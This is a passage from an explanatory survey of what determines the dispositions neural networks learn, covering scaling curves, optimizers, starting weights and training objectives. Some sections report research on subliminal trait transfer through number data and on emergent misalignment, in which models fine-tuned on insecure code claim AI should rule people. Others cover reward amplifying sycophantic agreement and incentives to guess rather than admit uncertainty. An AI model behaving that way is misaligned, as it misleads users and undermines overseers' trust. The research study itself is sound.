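*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reported a less one-sided result, finding substantial effects from architecture, model size, image resolution and the set of labels. Part of the disagreement may be due to its use of average accuracy on the shifted tests instead of distance from a fitted line. An architecture that improves accuracy on both tests raises the average but can leave $\rho$ unchanged.

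Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same idea to language models, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one set of text against its loss on another. The points for one type of model form a smooth curve, which they call *loss-to-loss scaling*:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two sets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach on them, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the points. As training continues, a model moves down its curve. The researchers then changed one factor, trained again, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve.

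Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve a long way, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size or context length hardly moved it. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. The results below are for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens. Test loss is lower when the model gives the correct answers higher probability on average, and MMLU is a test of exam questions in many subjects.

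| Pretraining corpus | Mamba, average of five tests | Llama, average of five tests | Mamba, MMLU | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 5.33 |

In each row, Mamba and Llama had the same loss on the corpus they were trained on. Changing the corpus from C4 to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, cut the MMLU loss by about 3, while changing the architecture altered it by 0.3 at most. The architectures differed more on some individual tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama had a loss of 5.73 when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 5.96 when trained on the Pile. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27, so changing the architecture made a bigger difference than changing the corpus from FineWeb-Edu to the Pile.

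This method compares models at equal loss, so it doesn't measure how much compute each architecture needs to reach that loss. An LSTM could lie on the same curve as a transformer and still need 29 times the compute to reach the same point. A developer with a fixed budget who chose the LSTM would then end up with a much worse model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend choosing the architecture for efficiency and the data for performance on the intended tasks, which is reasonable advice if capability is the goal.

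The evidence on optimizers is weaker. Mayilvahanan and colleagues planned to compare Adam with AdamW, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge, so the team excluded them. The remaining runs varied the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero. *Nexus* (2026) tests a training method designed to favor certain low points of the loss over others. At 1.2 billion parameters, its pretraining loss differed from the ordinary method's by only 0.007, but its MMLU loss was lower by 0.086. The MMLU difference is small compared with the differences between corpora in the table, but it shows that nearly equal pretraining loss doesn't guarantee equal results.

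Equal test loss may not mean equal test scores either. The curve for Mamba fits ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, though Mamba never scored above chance on it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on other tasks followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of the cases it reviewed, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

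### Agreement on words

Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether models on the same curve also behave alike. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked at individual predictions instead of averages. They trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) models with 130 to 169 million parameters on the same text in the same order, using six seeds per architecture. Adding existing transformers of up to 12 billion parameters gave them 1,418 checkpoints. They measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to more than 110,000 words in ordinary English sentences.

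They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple statistics: the word's frequency in the training corpus, how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence, and its 5-gram probability, which reflects how often it follows the four words before it. At the best point in training, these statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

That point comes early, when models rely most on word frequency. The fit then drops sharply as they learn more complicated patterns, but stays above 50% even for the largest models. The 98% therefore mostly describes models that have learned little beyond which words are common.

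The direct comparison between architectures is better evidence that they behave alike. From the 80th training step onward, the log-probabilities of any two of the newly trained models correlated at 0.93 or higher, whether or not the models shared an architecture. All the models also went through the same phases, with their predictions following word frequency first and longer word sequences later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the biggest influence on these phases, but they could not test this because every model had the same objective.

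Two models can make similar predictions for nearly every word and still have different dispositions. If a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, one model might give "Yes" a probability of 60% as the first word of its reply, while another gives "No" 60%. The first model will usually agree with the user and the second usually won't, but one such word among 110,000 has almost no effect on a correlation. Even a correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, and that 14% could include all the differences that matter for a disposition.

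The test sentences were also unlikely to reveal dispositions. They came from existing web text rather than user requests, and the researchers left out any sentence with a capitalized word after the first word or a notable chance of being toxic. The new models had trained on only about 2 billion tokens, with no later training as assistants.

### What released models show

Training models from scratch is expensive, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, gathered information on 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They trained a statistical model to predict each language model's test scores from its size and number of training tokens, then added details of its architecture and data. This reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. The largest improvement was on Lambada, where a model has to predict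 the last word of a passage. The average error there fell from 9.51 to 6.85 percentage points.

Apart from scale, the most useful details were mostly about data. Models with more code in their training text were better at programming, but they did worse on several language tests when code made up more than about 20–25% of that text. Architectural choices unrelated to size had small effects both before and after a correction for publication bias.

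This figure is a share of the variation among existing models, so it has the usual weaknesses of such shares. The architectures varied little because Liu and colleagues included only transformers and left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Liu and colleagues tested two findings from their regression by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The first, which concerns something closer to a disposition, linked web-like text to worse scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. In the new runs, accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, as predicted, but on a more sensitive measure based on loss, the model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than the one trained on 30%. The results for the second finding, about code, agreed with the regression. A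 few small runs can't establish how much of a model's truthfulness depends on web text, but they do test the correlation in a controlled comparison.

### Differences that nobody meant to introduce

Swapping one factor at a time is hard because a new architecture may need different hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, only 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only 4 combinations of settings per model size, Lourie and colleagues could not see any regular relationship between size and loss. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

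Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty about their recipe multipliers is larger than their error bars show. Gundlach and colleagues usually tried three learning rates each time they changed a component, on models of only 3.6 million parameters. Some of the apparent differences between components could therefore come from how well the settings suited each one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gaps they measured, including the one between LSTMs and transformers.

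The starting weights can also differ by accident, even when the seed is the same. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from research on small language models by their AI system, Qiushi Engine. The system removed part of a transformer's mechanism for handling word positions and tested whether this changed the benefit of a data treatment that replaced repeated passages with compact restatements. Both versions of the network used the same seed, so their common parts should have started with the same weights.

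The two versions of the network used the same seed, but 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of weights) they shared had different starting values. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes numbers from that sequence as it builds each part of the network. The two versions took them in a different order, so many later parts received different numbers.

With these starting weights, the estimated interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. After the system copied the shared weights from one version to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The smaller network still performed worse overall, so removing the component did have an effect, but the apparent interaction disappeared.

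An interaction is a difference between two differences, so errors in any of the four results affect it, which makes it easier to get wrong than the effect of a single change. Copying weights works only for parts that two networks share. A transformer and a Mamba model have different internal parts, so researchers comparing them have to train each combination with several seeds. Michaelov and colleagues used six seeds for each new architecture, while Patel and Han used one for each of the 49 combinations in their grid.

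## When do architecture, optimizer and starting weights decide what is learned?

Architecture, optimizer and starting weights matter most when more than one solution fits the training data, because they then determine which one the model learns. If only one solution fits, any training method that works will find it. Having many solutions that fit is called underspecification. The training loss does not reveal it, and it can occur even in a model with two weights.

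### Three models with zero loss

Suppose a model predicts $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The weights that give zero loss are those on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$.

With a squared-error loss, the gradient is $2(\hat{y}-5)$ times the input. Gradient descent therefore moves the second weight twice as fast as the first, and from a start at (0, 0) it reaches the line at (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, which is roughly what Adam does on its first step, so both weights move equally fast and reach the line at (5/3, 5/3). If gradient descent starts at (3, 0) instead, the model initially predicts 3, and training raises the prediction to 5 by adding 0.4 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second.

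| Training method | Final weights | Loss | Prediction for input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 | 7.6 |

In this model, gradient descent always ends at the perfect solution nearest to its starting point. Architecture can also determine which solution is learned. If the network used one shared weight for both inputs, (5/3, 5/3) would be the only perfect solution, and the network would predict 5 whichever optimizer trained it.

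More data helps only if it rules out some of the solutions that fit the existing data. A second example with input (2, 4) and target 10 would rule out none, and neither would a million more along the same line. An example with input (2, 1) and target 4 would leave (1, 2) as the only solution, so all three runs would end there.

Image classifiers were an early example of this in real networks. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and its texture usually point to the same label, so a network can rely on either. Convolutional networks tended to rely on texture, and *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examines where that preference comes from.

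### Where does the preference for simple solutions come from?

A deep network often has far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of solutions fit the examples perfectly, and most of them do badly on new inputs. Training still tends to find one that does well. The usual explanation is that networks are biased toward simple functions, as Goldblum and colleagues found in untrained GPT-2 networks. Researchers disagree about where this bias comes from.

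One explanation for why neural networks tend to learn simple functions is that many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. If so, almost any method that finds a perfect fit to the training data will find a simple function, and this tendency comes mainly from the architecture. The other explanation is that gradient descent follows a particular path through that space, which leads to solutions a random search would rarely find.

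Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the case for volume. They treated a function $f$ as one particular way of labeling a set of test examples, and considered only networks with no errors on the training set $S$. By training between ten thousand and a million networks from random starts, they estimated how often SGD found each function. They compared this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit:

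$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures, including LSTMs, and for Adam as well as SGD. Because $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, the team concluded that volume was the main influence and the optimizer a secondary one. But random weights almost never fit a real training set, so the team estimated $P_B$ with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

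In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew network weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. This "guess and check" method is feasible only for tiny training sets, because random guessing gets 16 two-way labels all correct once in 65,536 tries on average. On such sets, the networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with SGD.

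Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn from between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller range of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how this kind of network classifies anything. Rescaling does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny as soon as every example is classified correctly, and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train networks that guess and check had found, and nearly all of them improved even though they already fit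 the data perfectly.

The cleanest way to separate the two accounts is to hold the architecture and data fixed and compare typical random networks that fit the data with trained ones. Any difference must come from the optimizer and its starting point. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for up to 600 training images, far beyond the reach of guessing. They used small networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time, and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. From its path they could estimate how many weight settings have each combination, though a single estimate took up to 645 hours. These are the results for their base network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

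| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 training images, found a clear advantage for the optimizer, while a more recent study with far more examples favored volume. But the conclusion depends somewhat on the measure. The random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure the optimizer's advantage grew. When the comparison was with small-batch SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. These results also come from a network with only 76,000 two-valued weights, so they may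 not apply to language models.

Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Random fitting gets a network to 75% accuracy on ten-way classification, where chance is 10%, so volume explains much of the accuracy. But a randomly fitted network still makes at least a third more errors than a trained one.

Increasing the spread of the starting weights can weaken a network's preference for simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions that take seven bits and return one. The training data covered 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a network needs a strong bias toward simplicity just to offset the greater number of complex functions. The bias was about that strong when the starting weights had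 a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, it was weaker, and the networks generalized much worse on simple target functions. These networks still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but that was too little to offset the number of complex ones. Both sets of networks did poorly on very complex targets.

The study attributes the difference to volume, but a wider range of starting weights also changes where the optimizer begins. Given what Peleg and Hein found about SGD and large weights, some of the difference could come from the path the optimizer takes from there.

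### Same data, same start, different optimizer

A network trained with a different optimizer can have the same error and still make different predictions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility of large American stocks. They crossed four architectures with three optimizers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that rescales whole matrices of weights at once. To measure how far two networks $f$ and $g$ disagree, they used the distance between their predictions on the same $N$ test cases:

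$$D(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}$$

In the strictest version of the experiment, the team trained networks with two optimizers, using identical starting weights and the same batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the networks differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs of either optimizer with new seeds. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the size of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. When the team used the forecasts to pick stocks, the choice of optimizer changed the amount of trading by up to 58% among portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns.

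Stock volatility is close to an ideal case for the optimizer to affect what is learned. The data are so noisy that a simple linear formula had a lower error than any of the networks, which means that many different solutions can score alike. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer made more difference than changing the seed. The exception was the transformer trained with Adam and with Muon, which is the pair most like a language model.

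Pascanu and colleagues found a more qualitative difference between optimizers. They trained a small network on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier digits. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, an optimizer that also takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, it kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix the forgetting. The researchers suggest that Shampoo makes fewer wasteful changes to the weights and so disturbs less of what the network has already learned. They add that this could be useful when fine-tuning a large pretrained model, because its architecture can no longer be changed but the optimizer can.

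Not every optimizer setting has a lasting effect of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared small networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. Most of the learning rate's effect disappeared, because a higher rate had mainly moved the network further along the same path. The networks still differed depending on how strongly the optimizer rescaled each weight's step, which is the main difference between SGD and Adam. The learning-rate result fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that learning rates hardly moved a language model's loss-to-loss curve.

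### How much does the seed matter in pretraining?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, put together 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text, and those of one size differed only in the seed.

The scores on multiple-choice tests were nearly the same for every seed at a given size. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers, and both had suffered sudden spikes in their loss. The individual answers were much less stable than the scores. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

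$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models trained on the same text choose the same answer only 62.5% of the time. Over the same period, each run's answers kept getting closer to its own final ones, so the runs were settling down, but on different answers.

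Small models get many of these questions wrong, and when a model can't answer a question, its choice rests on a slight preference that a new seed can easily change. The disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't mean that half of what the models learned was accidental, and stronger models would probably agree more. The study's closest measures of a disposition were tests of gender bias. Their results varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues think this mostly reflects unreliable tests. So the runs are good evidence that the seed rarely changes how capable a small model is, but they don't establish how much it changes a disposition.

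### Can starting weights hold a prior?

Starting weights don't have to be random. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) tried to build a preference for simple grammars into the starting weights of an LSTM. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and disputes what it achieved.

The method starts with a Bayesian model that defines artificial languages and gives shorter definitions a higher prior probability. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the LSTM trains on a language drawn from this prior. The method then adjusts the original's weights in the direction that would have made the copy do better on new strings from that language. These rounds produce starting weights from which the network can learn many such languages quickly. McCoy and Griffiths reported that the network learned 56 test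 languages about as well as a Bayesian learner and far better than an ordinary network.

Well and colleagues object that a Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that applies throughout learning, while McCoy and Griffiths' method only chooses good starting weights. Training still minimizes cross-entropy, which they say favors wrong solutions for such languages. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained for several dozen more passes, the training loss kept falling but the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

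They also questioned the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. One test language consists of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 strings, each with at most 16 *a*'s, the network scored perfectly on the original measure. But it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 *a*'s, and training on 100,000 strings raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and would succeed at any length. An LSTM can represent a counter, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

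Still, 38 is more than twice the longest case in the training data, so the network had done more than memorize. Plausibly, the starting weights held a useful bias that further training could gradually remove. The two-weight model has the same limitation, since its start at (3, 0) affects the answer only until an example rules out the nearby solutions. One could argue that stopping early turns such a start into a prior, because training has time to reach only the solutions close to it. Well and colleagues reply that the method doesn't specify how many passes would give the right prior.

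### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is given an instruction, such as to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A student trains on the numbers alone. Afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, and may also express enthusiasm for cats. Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but not between models that started from independent random weights.

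The two-weight model suggests why the starting weights should matter. Suppose a teacher starts at (0, 0) and learns the original example, which moves it to (1, 2). A student then trains only on the input (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 1. If the student also started at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 0). Its prediction for the teacher's example, (1, 2), rises from 0 to 1, toward the teacher's answer of 5, though it never saw that example. If the student started at (3, 0), the same training takes it to (1, 0), but its prediction for (1, 2) falls from 3 to 1, away from the teacher's answer. Cloud and colleagues proved something similar for neural networks under certain conditions. When teacher and student share their starting weights, a small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

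Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) identified which kinds of sharing matter in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small base models a preference for an animal, had them generate numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. The table shows their results for Pythia models. The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the animal, compared with a student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The last column covers only students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical gain, especially in the lower rows.

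| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In subliminal learning, sharing the original random weights clearly helps a trait pass from one model to another, though a trait can pass without it. Most of this effect disappears when the two models are pretrained on the same text in different orders, because they have diverged by the time fine-tuning begins. In a second family, the OLMo models, sharing a pretraining corpus mattered at least as much as sharing random weights. The starting weights that matter for subliminal learning are therefore partly a product of data.

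Studies also partly disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as close to a random network, which turns a preference for cats into arbitrary shifts in the numbers it produces. On this view, only a student with much the same internal structure could turn those shifts back into the preference, and shuffling the numbers should destroy the signal, as earlier studies had found. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Some of the signal can therefore come from how often the teacher produces each number.

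Tang and colleagues also got the effect by training all the weights of a Pythia model with plain SGD, although SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The effect therefore doesn't require an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Some researchers had suggested that it did.

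### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should rule over people. Broad misbehavior that results from narrow harmful training is called *emergent misalignment*. It is one of the clearest cases in which the data do not seem to determine which disposition a model learns.

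Training on bad medical advice has the same effect. The model could learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine, and every training example is consistent with both rules. Models tend to learn the general rule, though a person who read the data might well expect the narrow one.

Soligo, Turner and Nanda investigated why. They trained a narrow model by adding a penalty for changing its answers outside medicine, which shows that the network can represent the narrow rule. They reported that the general solution was more stable and required a smaller change to the weights, as measured by weight norm. If so, the explanation resembles the two-weight model, in which gradient descent ends at the nearest perfect solution. Pascanu and colleagues describe a related view of large networks. When there are more solutions, one is more likely to lie close to the starting weights, and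 gradient descent will tend to find it because it takes small local steps.

A rival explanation, which doesn't require a preference for small changes, is that a model can't always tell whether a question is medical. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be one for a doctor or a dentist. Suppose the model is 60% sure that a question is medical. Under the narrow rule, it should give the bad answer a probability of only about 0.6, for a loss of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. Even if it is 95% sure, the loss is about 0.05. Under the general rule, it can always give the bad answer with full confidence, so the general rule has the lower loss even if every question in the dataset is medical.

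The narrow model did have a higher loss on bad medical advice than the general one after the researchers removed the penalty, which supports the hedging explanation. But the loss could also be higher because the narrow rule takes a larger change to the weights and training hadn't finished making it. If hedging is the reason, the general rule fits the data better and the objective itself favors it, whereas the weight-norm explanation assumes that the data are underspecified and that the optimizer and the pretrained weights determine the choice. Stating the field in every training prompt would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it would make clear which questions are medical and so remove the reason to hedge. If the model still learned to give bad advice about everything, hedging could not be the main cause.

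Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a different solution by training on one narrow dataset with several learning schedules. They found no strong run that was better aligned on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This result is compatible with both explanations and suggests that adjusting the schedule is not a promising way to prevent the problem. Changing the data is more direct, because examples of good advice on other subjects would rule out the general rule, much as the input (2, 1) ruled out all but one pair of weights.

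The misbehavior is also uneven, with far worse answers to some questions than to others. Zhang and colleagues could predict which ones from the model's internal activations on those questions before any harmful fine-tuning. This worked with both the instruction-tuned model they later fine-tuned and the pretrained model it came from. Some of the pattern was therefore already in the pretrained weights before fine-tuning on bad advice.

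## How much does the training objective add to the data?

With unlimited text and an unlimited network, the pretraining objective would give a model no preferences of its own. Suppose that 70% of documents continue a certain phrase with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61. At 90% the loss would be 0.76, and at 50% it would be 0.69. In general, if $p$ is the distribution of the data and $q$ is the model's, the loss is

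$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the *KL divergence* from $q$ to $p$, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's predictions match the data exactly.

This is a property of cross-entropy that some other objectives lack. If a model scored one point for each correct guess, always guessing "yes" would average 0.70 points per guess, while guessing "yes" 70% of the time would average only 0.58.

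The argument also requires enough data, a network that can represent the distribution, and user prompts that resemble the training text. Hallucination, the generation of plausible falsehoods, is a good test case because it can arise when any of these conditions fails.

### Why base models make up birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if every document in the training data were true.

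Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. To estimate how many it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method, in which the share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which bring it to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples.

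Calibration is where the objective comes in. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would have a high loss, because documents that mention birthdays usually give the date. The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. It then shows that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

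where the classifier has to tell valid statements from random errors, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures how differently the model's own text and the training text are distributed around the threshold. If $\delta$ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling all its probabilities above the threshold up or down, so training on cross-entropy tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that avoids these errors has to be miscalibrated.

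When the data don't supply a date, the objective favors giving one anyway. Changing either the data or the objective could help. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Their bound on hallucinations about facts that appear only once holds for any architecture.

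Limited networks cause other errors. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it trains on. The loss includes only contexts that occur in the training text, so it doesn't directly determine how the model responds to unusual prompts outside that text. That depends on inductive bias, as in the two-weight model.

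Kalai and colleagues blame a different kind of scoring for the hallucinations that survive later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. If tests instead deducted nine points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure. Guessing when it was 30% sure would lose six points on average.

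This part of the account has weaker support. Developers may well train and select models to do well on benchmarks, but a benchmark is not a training objective. The survey of benchmarks also doesn't compare models trained under different grading rules. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, which fits the account, but that stage changed the data as well as the objective.

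### Reward multiplies what is already there

Reinforcement learning doesn't try to match a dataset. In its standard form, the model earns a reward $r(y)$ for each response $y$ and pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response under the new model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same expression applies whether the rewards come from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

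The best possible $\pi$ has a simple formula, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves in a few lines. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

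The sum is a KL divergence again, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Physicists call $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 1% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is one unit higher than for any other response. With $\beta=0.25$, the formula multiplies the probability of agreeing by $e^4\approx 54.6$ before normalizing. The new probability is $0.546/(0.546+0.99)$, or about 36%. These are the results for other starting points and penalties:

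| Starting probability | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta=0.25$, the same reward raises a behavior's probability by 35 percentage points if it starts at 1%, by 76 points if it starts at 10%, and not at all if it starts at 0%. The effects of the reward and the starting model multiply, so the result can't be split into a share for each. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

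The two do add up on a log-odds scale. A probability of 1% is −4.6 on this scale, and the reward adds 4, which gives −0.6. But these numbers don't give meaningful shares either, because they have opposite signs. The −4.6 itself also results from earlier data, earlier objectives and the architecture.

The formula gives the best result that training could reach, which real training only approximates. Many runs also drop the penalty. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so what matters is whether it ever produces the behavior during training. In its last stage of training, OLMo 2 1B generated 768 responses per step. At that rate, a behavior with a probability of one in a million would appear about once every 1,300 steps.

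### Random rewards

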